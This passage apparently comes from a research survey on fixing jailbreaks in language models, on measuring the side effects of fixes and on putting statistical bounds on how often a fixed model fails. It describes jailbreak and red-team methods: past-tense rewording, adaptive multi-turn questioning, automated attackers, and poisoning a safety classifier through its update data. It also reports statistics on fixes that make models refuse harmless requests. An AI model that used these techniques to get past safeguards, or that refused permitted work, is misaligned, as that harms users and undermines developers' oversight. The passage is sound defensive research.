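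Anthropic did not publish a miss rate with the update. It reported only that a check found the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without a miss rate, the 85% reduction is hard to interpret, because it would be the same whether or not the requests no longer diverted were harmless. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests and the new one diverts 150 of them, so Fable 5 now answers the other 850. If all 850 are harmless, the update has not reduced safety, but if five come from someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, it may have reduced safety seriously.

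A classifier that blocks nearly all biology requests will miss few harmful ones, so some increase in misses would be unsurprising once it blocks less. The increase may well be tiny, but outsiders can't tell without a published miss rate. Developers can publish one, as OpenAI did for its GPT-5.6 monitors.

### Evidence for new safety gaps

There is much less evidence about the other error in the two-weight example, where a fix lets through a harmful request that the system used to block. In the most direct experiment, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*) trained two open 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing prompts in one domain, then measured refusals in six others.

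Training Mistral 7B to stop refusing cybersecurity prompts reduced its refusals of them from 67% to 6%. It also reduced refusals in a separate category of safety prompts from 94% to 64%. Training the model instead to stop refusing the safety prompts did wider damage, reducing refusals of cybersecurity prompts from 67% to 10% and of prompts about religious bias from 96.5% to 39.5%. Mistral's score on a general knowledge exam barely changed.

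The damage roughly followed similarities that existed before training. In Mistral, the activations for cybersecurity prompts resembled those for safety prompts in particular, while the activations for safety prompts overlapped with those for every other domain. Developers might be able to use such measurements to decide which domains to test most thoroughly after an update.

Mushtaq and colleagues tried to weaken refusals, so their result applies most directly to updates that reduce false positives. A developer who trains a model to answer more cybersecurity questions could make it answer harmful questions on other subjects. A jailbreak fix, by contrast, is meant to make the model refuse more. The evidence that increasing refusals also opens gaps is mostly indirect and comes from comparisons between successive models.

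In those comparisons, newer models are sometimes less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their predecessors on 40 scenarios in which an agent might break a rule to reach its target. Violations fell for five models and rose for four, with the clearest rises for Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9). In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), attack success rates rose between generations of GPT and Claude models and fell for Pixtral and Qwen. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then mostly fell back with Fable 5.1. But a new version can differ from the old one in its data, training methods and abilities, so none of these studies can show that a particular fix made a model less safe.

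In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied one thing at a time. They took 75 small models that had completed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and made two versions of each by giving them the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then tested all the versions on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on its partner in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

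If larger models behave similarly, many weak spots come from pretraining, and repeating the safety training will not move them. Replacing the underlying model will then move these weak spots, making a list of old jailbreaks a poorer guide to the new system. The study doesn't rule out that a fix also moves them, because adding new training examples is a bigger change than reordering old ones.

New gaps may also go undocumented because attackers who find them have good reason to keep quiet, whereas users whose harmless requests are refused can see the mistake and complain. The small number of documented gaps therefore doesn't show that new gaps are rare.

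### Replaying old cases

Developers can limit both side effects by including old cases in the new training or rerunning them before release. In the two-weight example, the developer could retrain on the harmless request and harmful request A as well as the jailbreak. Weights of (1.5, 0.3) would classify all three correctly, with scores of 0.42, 0.75 and 0.6, but would misclassify other requests. The score of a harmless request at (0.4, 0) would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, so the classifier would block it. The score of a harmful request at (0.6, −1.5) would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, so the classifier would let it through.

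Mushtaq and colleagues also found that replay during training helped only partly. They repeated the safety experiment with examples of correct refusals from the other domains mixed in. Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity prompts recovered completely, to 69.5%, but its rate on religious bias prompts reached only 56.5%, compared with 96.5% originally.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains that developers can train a new model under a limit on negative flips, which may be as low as zero. The limit applies to the cases they have collected. Flips in other cases are hard to predict, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that predicted them reliably across different kinds of task.

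Developers can also use a replayed test set to decide whether to accept a change. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), an automated system proposed new instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested each proposal on the same 90 cases. It accepted one change that cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% and left the rate of unsafe behavior at 1.1%. It rejected two others that raised the unsafe rate to 2.2% and 3.3%. With so few cases, these decisions depended on one or two answers. The system had at first rejected the change it later accepted, because a platform error had removed one case, which raised the unsafe rate from 1 in 90 to 1 in 89.

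OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a larger replay test, made up of difficult conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. Compared with GPT-5.4, the safety score rose from 0.790 to 0.822 for harassment but fell from 1.000 to 0.925 for extremism and from 0.943 to 0.868 for hate. OpenAI traced the drop for hate to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. A lower score on a replay test therefore doesn't always mean that the model has become less safe, and such a test can also miss a real decline.

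OpenAI also took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, regenerated the final reply in each with GPT-5.5, and estimated how often the new replies would break its policies. This checks behavior on ordinary requests as well as on known hard cases. OpenAI warns that the estimates can be significantly biased, partly because traffic changes over time and the test can't fully recreate the original conditions.

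Replay is better at preventing false positives than at preventing new gaps. Most people will ask for much the same things next month as last month, so old conversations are a reasonable sample of future harmless requests. But an adaptive attacker will look for inputs that the developer has not collected. People also tried the old attacks in a test set against the previous system, and these may be very different from the attacks that work on the new one.

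## How far a fix reaches beyond the reported prompt

Developers usually learn of a jailbreak from one report or a few, but they want the fix to stop the whole technique. To test this, researchers hold some attacks out of the training examples and try them on the fixed system. These attacks may differ from the training examples only in the harmful request, or they may use a new variant, a new technique, another language or a longer conversation. The same fix can block nearly everything in one held-out set and very little in another.

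### Learning a technique from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defense can learn from very few reports. They gave five kinds of defense one to a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak techniques. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per technique that applied it to other harmful requests, and the defenses learned from these imitations and ordinary chatbot queries. The protected models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, are now long out of date.

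A retrained safety classifier that checks inputs did best. After seeing one example of each technique, it reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6% when the same techniques were used with new requests. On variants it had not seen, such as a request hidden in a different code, the reduction was 93.6%. If an attack originally worked half the time, these reductions would leave the original working 0.2% of the time and a variant 3.2% of the time. With 50 independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of success with the original and about an 80% chance with the variant.

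Another defense generated text-matching rules, a more flexible version of blocking a phrase. With one example of each technique, the rules cut the success rate of the original techniques more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did. Attacks on the system with the retrained classifier succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier was retrained without the imitations, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set.

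Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so none came from an attacker adapting to the retrained classifier. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the defense worked might design attacks that evade it. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, but they suspect this is partly because the harmless training examples and test requests both came from WildChat.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, rebuilt the system with newer models and report that Anthropic uses the approach in its own safeguards. They trained a classifier until it recognized at least 90% of held-out jailbreaks from each of three techniques, so the 90% was a target for ending the training, not an independent measurement. The classifier blocked almost no harmless exam questions. Their experiment repeats the result for jailbreaks that use the same technique, but not the result for variants. They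 also found that an attacker who gets crafted examples into the update can corrupt the classifier, so the updating process needs protection too.

### The cost of closing a known weakness

In 2024, many models that refused a harmful request would answer it if the user reworded it in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that this worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 74 of 100 requests, given 20 attempts at each. To try to fix this, they trained the model to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations in varying proportions, and tested it on the other 50. They measured false refusals on 100 harmless requests about the same topics.

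| Refusals as a share of the added training data | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix clearly worked on requests outside the training data, and it took little effort. But of the versions that stopped every attack, even the one that refused the fewest harmless requests refused seven times as many as the original model. Going beyond 5% increased false positives without improving safety (the 2% in the next row is a single request). Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off.

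Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a 30% share of refusals, the attack success rate fell to 8% or less in every model, but the models then refused between 80% and 99% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The effect of a 5% share varied by model, so a recipe that works on one model may fail on another. It eliminated the attack on Google's Gemma 2 9B but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam from 72% to 43%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it reduced the attack success rate only from 51% to 47%.

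Park and colleagues also tried a more precise repair. They identified the parts of each model that were active specifically when the past-tense attack worked, adjusted those parts, and trained the model to refuse with the adjustment in place. The attack then succeeded 8% to 19% of the time. But the repaired models refused 67% to 88% of the harmless requests, up from 13% to 71% before the repair, so even a fix aimed at particular components had broad side effects.

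This side effect is avoidable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training against a different technique reduced refusals of harmless requests while preserving refusals of harmful ones.

### Steering a model toward a safer one

A developer who already has a safer model can use its answers to fix a weaker one. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) did this with a learned prefix of 50 tokens. They first trained the prefix to make the weaker model imitate the safer model's answers, then refined it on pairs of answers, rewarding the safer model's answer over the weaker model's own. For one small model, this took 1,079 examples and under two hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 96 processor-hours to train the safer model.

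Arif and colleagues trained separate prefixes for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. The toxicity prefix worked well on unseen prompts, including prompts from a different collection. In their tests, which sampled 25 continuations per prompt, the toxic rate of Llama 2 7B fell from 99.2% to 12.5% on held-out prompts from the training collection and from 84.2% to 5.8% on prompts from the other collection. Llama 3 8B improved less, from 98.3% to 45.8% on the former and from 80.8% to 17.5% on the latter.

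Attack success rates on 320 harmful requests, taken from a collection not used in training, fell from around 70% to zero in all three models tested. But Arif and colleagues had deliberately made these models compliant beforehand by training them on ordinary instructions. Restoring refusals to such a model is probably easier than blocking a technique that defeats a model with working safety training. The main results also pair the attack success rate with a measure of fluency, which would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

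The prefixes did not transfer between risks. The toxicity prefix did not reduce gender bias. The bias prefix appeared to eliminate toxicity, but text quality fell so sharply that Arif and colleagues don't count this as a success.

Combining fixes was even harder. Averaging the two prefixes returned the toxic rate to 100%, the same as with no fix. The best compromise was to train one prefix on toxicity and then on bias, with half of the toxicity examples mixed back in. Bias nearly disappeared, but the toxic rate rose from 43% to 58%. A developer who fixes jailbreaks one after another in this way could partly undo each earlier fix.

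### How the held-out set decides the result

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly updated an open model that already had strong defenses and tested it against several kinds of attack. In each round, an automated attacker trained on its successful attacks against the model, and the researchers then trained the model to refuse them. These are the attack success rates over two rounds.

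| Attack | Original model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published technique covered in training | 68.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The automated attacker, latest version | 73% | 9% | 7% |
| A published technique left out of training | 100% | 96% | 38% |

After one round, a developer could have truthfully reported an attack success rate of either 0% or 96%. The figures for the omitted technique probably exaggerate the danger, because they come from a rule-based judge. When another model judged the original system's answers, most of these attacks counted as failures. The 7% probably understates the danger, because nobody retrained the attacker against the final model. In the first round, retraining the attacker raised its success rate against the updated model from 4% to 9%.

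The easiest test keeps the jailbreak technique and changes only the request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes such a test, with 100 jailbroken requests for training and 100 others in the same format for testing. This kind of test can show that a model has learned more than a list of forbidden topics, but a model that scores well could still fail completely on a different technique.

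Public test sets have a further problem, because developers may have trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available classifiers on published prompts and 145 newly written ones. The classifier with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the published prompts were in its training data, but the new prompts may also be harder, since many present a harmful request as business or research. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points, which is within the margin of error for a set this small. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a detector that scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 unseen examples.

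Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training tends to generalize across languages, even though it failed to generalize across tenses. Most people would consider a change of tense much smaller than a change of language, so intuition is a poor guide to which held-out set will be difficult. But refusal training does not always carry over to other languages. Young cites studies in which classifiers did worse outside English, and one in which ChatGPT gave unsafe answers far more often in languages with little training data. To claim that a fix works across languages, a developer would have to test it on translated attacks.

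Longer conversations are often a harder test than single messages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, says attacks spread over several messages succeed partly because safety training data consists mainly of short, single exchanges. A fix trained on one-message attacks may therefore miss the same request when it builds up gradually. Training on long conversations seems to carry over to short ones more easily. *TRACE* (2026) treats a single message as a conversation of length one, and reports that a model trained on whole conversations also resisted a strong single-message attacker.

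### Whether attackers simply move on

On the optimistic reading of these experiments, developers can fix jailbreaks with little effort as they appear, and each fix covers enough of the technique to stay ahead of attackers. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. When a classifier was trained only on the first month, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A classifier retrained every week missed an average of 0.3%, compared with about 4% for one that was never retrained, at the same false positive rate of 0.1%.

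The weekly retraining needed no new human labels because the classifier labeled each week's requests itself and then learned from those labels. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the previous week's version to recognize most of the new ones. But Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 templates, which they sampled by popularity on a website and paired with different harmful requests. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier. Their data is therefore a reasonable model of people who copy jailbreaks from the internet but a poor model of attackers who invent their own.

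In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the attacker switched strategies between rounds but succeeded far less often, with its overall success rate falling from 73% to 9%. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of its successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second, when technical language and hypothetical questions largely replaced them. A more pessimistic view is that a fix might only move attackers to another strategy, and Peng and colleagues themselves mention strong defenses that people broke within hours of release.

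Commercial models show a similar shift. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, found that fixed disguises had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise each attempt based on the model's last response.

Safety training can make another attack technique easier. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs to reach a given chance of success. One automated attack never reached a 50% chance of success against the ordinary version of Qwen3 4B, but it did against the version with additional safety training. The same training made the model more robust to other attacks, especially for disinformation and harmful expert advice, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have seen only improvement.

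The right reading depends largely on who is attacking. If a fix covers a published jailbreak technique and its obvious variants, someone who copied the jailbreak will probably give up or wait for the next one. A skilled attacker will look for a technique outside the training data, where the evidence that fixes work is much weaker.

Whether a rapid fix is enough also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid fixes suit misuse that requires sustained access to a jailbroken system, because the developer has time to notice and respond. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, a fix made after the first successful attack comes too late, even if it stops every later use of the technique.

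## What repeated sampling can show about a fixed model

When one forbidden answer could cause serious harm, a developer has to show that the fixed system almost never gives one. The most direct method is to send the system many attack prompts, count the forbidden answers, and calculate how high the true rate could still be. The calculation is easy and assumes little, but showing that a rate is very low takes a very large number of trials.

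### Bounds from few or no failures

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from a collection, sends each to the fixed system once, and sees no forbidden answers. If the true rate is p, and the trials are independent, a clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a fixed model shows no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials the bound is 0.99%, so the model could still fail almost one time in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so showing the same thing takes about 4.6 million.

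The 95% describes the method rather than the system tested, and means that a tester who uses the method many times will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. This no longer holds if the developer keeps revising the fix and retesting until a test finds no failures. A system with a 1% failure rate passes a 300-trial test about 5% of the time. If a developer tests 20 revisions that all still fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The developer can avoid this by choosing the final version first, testing it once on new prompts, and publishing the result whatever it is.

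If some trials fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its upper end is the value of p at which x or fewer failures in n trials would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to x,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With x = 0 this reduces to the formula for a clean test.

| Forbidden answers in 300 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
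|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The table's bounds are one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which allows 2.5% at each end and also gives a lower bound. With three failures in 300, the two-sided interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. With no failures in 300, the two-sided upper bound is 1.2% instead of the one-sided 1.0%, so comparing two published bounds requires knowing which version each one uses.

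### What retries do

An attacker can repeat trials too. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% after 300. The tester therefore needs far more trials than the attacker. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over k attempts, the success rate per attempt must be at most about 0.05/k. Showing this takes about 60 × k trials with no successful attack, or 6,000 trials if the attacker makes 100 attempts.

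Angell and colleagues measured the effect of retries on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. A test with one answer per request would have rated the two models as equally safe.

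How much retrying a prompt helps an attacker depends on how the model's failures are spread across prompts. If every prompt works 1% of the time, retrying any of them raises the chance of success. Retrying makes no difference if 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success, even system | Chance of success, patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one random prompt once | 1% | 1% |
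| Tries one random prompt 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Tries 100 random prompts once each | 63% | 63% |
| Reuses a prompt that worked before | 1% | 100% |

A test that sends each prompt once can't distinguish a model that fails occasionally on any prompt from one that always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest, if their average failure rates are the same. The second model is safer against someone who keeps repeating one request, but much less safe once a working prompt is published, because everyone who copies it will succeed.

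Testers need to send the same prompts repeatedly to find out which kind of system they have, but repeats don't count as new prompts. Suppose a tester makes 300 trials by sending three random prompts 100 times each. The patchy system has a 97% chance of passing (0.99³), even though 1% of prompts always work against it. So n in a bound on the average over prompts must be the number of independently drawn prompts, not the number of answers.

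Real models fall between these extremes, and changing their settings can move them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled two older Llama 2 models 49 times per prompt at various temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

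Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, give a general formula for retries. Let P be the probability that the model answers a randomly chosen prompt safely. The chance that k attempts on that prompt all get safe answers is Pᵏ, so the average chance that the attacker fails is

1 − Πₖ = E[Pᵏ],

where Πₖ is the attack success rate after k attempts. As k grows, the less safe prompts give way and the average depends increasingly on the safest ones. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, the attacker's chance of failing shrinks slowly, in proportion to k^(−ν), where ν depends on how common such prompts are. If even the safest prompt has some risk, an extra factor of e^(−μk) makes it shrink exponentially.

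The difference matters when an attacker can make many attempts. With ν = 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts reduces the attacker's chance of failing only tenfold, while in the even system it falls from 37% to practically zero. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, plain harmful requests followed the slower pattern. Adding text from an automated attack produced the faster pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger GPT model still showed the slower one. A developer could plot the attacker's chance of failing against the number of attempts, before and after a fix, to see whether the fix made many prompts almost perfectly safe or only made attackers retry more often. The formula describes large numbers of attempts, though, so a curve based on a few dozen may be misleading.

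### When the grader makes mistakes

A test with thousands of trials usually needs an automatic grader. Suppose the grader misses 20% of forbidden outputs and never flags a harmless one. If it flags nothing in 300 trials, the 0.99% bound applies to the rate of flagged outputs, which is 0.8 times the true rate of forbidden outputs. The bound on the true rate is therefore 0.99% ÷ 0.8, or 1.24%. Getting it back to 0.99% would take about 375 trials with no flags, and a bound of one in a million would take about 3.75 million.

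The miss rate is usually an estimate as well. If the 20% comes from 50 outputs that experts judged harmful, of which the grader missed 10, the true miss rate could be from 10% to 34%. At 34%, the bound rises to 1.5%. A grader may also miss some kinds of output much more often than others. If the jailbreak produces a kind of harmful answer the grader can't recognize, an average miss rate from other material can't correct the bound.

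Graders also raise false alarms. For a true rate p, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected share of flagged outputs as

(1 − miss rate) × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p).

A grader with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about three outputs in 300 trials even if the system were perfectly safe. People can check the flagged outputs and remove the false alarms, but they won't find the harmful outputs the grader missed unless they also check some that it passed.

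Such grading errors can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. In an example from the same paper, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the grader misses more successful attacks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. The same problem can affect comparisons of a model before and after a fix. If the fix makes the model give partial help where it used to refuse or comply outright, the grader's errors may change, and this may account for some of the apparent improvement. Developers can check this by having people grade a sample of outputs from both versions.

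### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Few testers can run millions of trials for every technique and language. Several newer methods estimate the rate of rare failures with far fewer samples, but they require more access to the model or stronger assumptions.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which means sampling from a different distribution and correcting for the difference. They alter the original model's activations so that it complies more often, and generate answers with the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

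In the paper's tests, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about this size, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It also gives an estimate rather than a confidence bound. If the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the real model does produce, the sample will probably contain no answers of that kind and the estimate will be too low.

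Rare prompts are a separate problem from rare answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, predicted the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure each test prompt's probability p of producing the forbidden behavior, even where p is tiny.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
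3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log₁₀ p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works one time in 10⁶ and the worst of 1,000 works one time in 10⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, or about one time in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or about one time in 60. A test that produced no forbidden answers could therefore still give reason to expect one when many more prompts are tried.

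Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

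Angell and colleagues got similarly good forecasts with their own estimates, using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the rest. But in both studies the new prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model, as an attacker will after a fix.

Two other methods search for the inputs on which a model fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a procedure that learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more heavily, and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. For models that fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times, it estimated the failure rate with a standard error of about 1% of that rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reaches rare failures in stages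 and requires only sending prompts and reading answers. It keeps the prompts with the most severe results, generates similar ones, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts get through each of four stages, the final failures have a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 answers, but they measured overlong and repetitive responses, which can get gradually worse. A refusal often doesn't show how close the model came to complying, so the method may work less well for jailbreaks.

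### Searching the possible answers

A tester who has the weights can also calculate the probability of any answer directly. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and a program can search this tree for forbidden answers instead of relying on random sampling to produce them. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025; presented at MLSys 2026) introduces the jailbreak oracle problem and BOA, a search program built to solve it this way.

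BOA first draws ten ordinary answers. If none is forbidden, it keeps a list of unfinished answers and repeatedly extends the most promising one. It chooses by generating several continuations of each and having another model score how close they come to a forbidden answer. BOA drops any unfinished answer that becomes too improbable. Because any particular long answer is improbable, the limit depends on length. By default, it is one ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical answer of the same length.

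Lin and colleagues ran BOA on eight open models with 128 harmful prompts, allowing ten minutes per prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found forbidden answers to 24.2% of the prompts, compared with 11.7% for random sampling that processed the same number of tokens. The difference was smaller for the 70-billion-parameter version, at 13.3% for BOA and 10.9% for random sampling.

These searches were much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a forbidden answer to 31 prompts, ran out of time on 89, and searched every path above the limit for only the remaining eight. More computing time would settle more cases, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

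The results also depended heavily on the sampling settings. By default, Llama 3.1 8B samples from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. When Lin and colleagues sampled from a fixed number of top tokens instead, BOA found forbidden answers to more than 90% of the prompts. For 30 of the 128 prompts, BOA found no forbidden answer under the default settings but found one after the settings changed slightly. A bound measured under one group of settings therefore doesn't apply to another. This matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can choose the settings.

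In slides for the conference, Lin and colleagues give an example in which the first forbidden answer appears in the 1,431st sample, and conclude that "finite sampling cannot establish safety". This is correct if safety means that no forbidden answer is possible. But the 1,430 clean samples would still have shown that forbidden answers are rare, with an upper bound of 0.21% on their rate, which is consistent with a true rate of around 1 in 1,431.

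Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree to find a lower bound on the total probability of harm. Their program adds up the probabilities of all the harmful answers it finds. It can stop extending an answer as soon as the partial text is harmful, because they count every continuation of a harmful text as harmful. The true probability can't be smaller than this sum, so the result doesn't have the 5% chance of being wrong that a 95% confidence bound has.

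On one request to Llama 3.2 3B, a search that generated only 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful response. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found nothing harmful, and its Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to about 5%. Together, these results leave a range of almost five orders of magnitude for the true value. The lower bound proves that the model can fail, but it is too low even to refute a claim that the rate is below one in a million. To support a claim that a gap is closed, a developer needs a low upper bound, which this search does not provide. The judge was a list of forbidden words, so it could count a harmless mention as harmful or miss a harmful paraphrase.

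### Why a bound covers only the prompts sampled

A bound on the average failure rate applies only to the collection of prompts the tester sampled from, as does Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its Fable 5 fix. An attacker may concentrate on a small part of that collection or use prompts from outside it.

Suppose 3,000 clean trials give a bound of 0.1%, and one variant of the jailbreak makes up 1% of the collection. Only about 30 of the trials then tested that variant, and 30 clean trials allow a failure rate of up to 9.5%. An attacker who uses only that variant could succeed almost 100 times as often as the overall bound. If the collection doesn't include the variant at all, the test provides no bound for it. Only a certificate could give a bound that doesn't depend on how often the tester sampled each part of the collection.

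Choosing a distribution is harder for conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, calculated bounds for 68 harmful goals related to cybercrime and to chemical and biological weapons. For each goal, they collected 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They defined several rules for drawing a random series of questions. One rule followed the links, and another moved closer to the harmful goal when the model answered and further away when it refused. For each goal and rule, they ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

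The table shows the median ends of these intervals for the cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions, some with known jailbreaks added | Questions that adapt to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% |
| Mistral Large | 65% to 89% | 57% to 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% to 31% | 32% to 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% |

A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4 using only random questions with known jailbreaks could have reported an upper bound of 21%, while adaptive questions about the same goals gave a lower bound of about 20%. Both intervals can be correct because they apply to different ways of choosing questions. The adaptive rule is still far simpler than the methods of a human attacker, who could write new questions and use information from the model's earlier answers.

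The samples were too small to show that any of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, was safe. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the two-sided upper bound on the failure rate is 7%. The method was more useful for showing danger, because a lower bound of 72% is alarming even if it is rough.

To forecast how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, developers can sample from real conversations, as OpenAI did when it regenerated old replies with GPT-5.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with the rates of misbehavior seen after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

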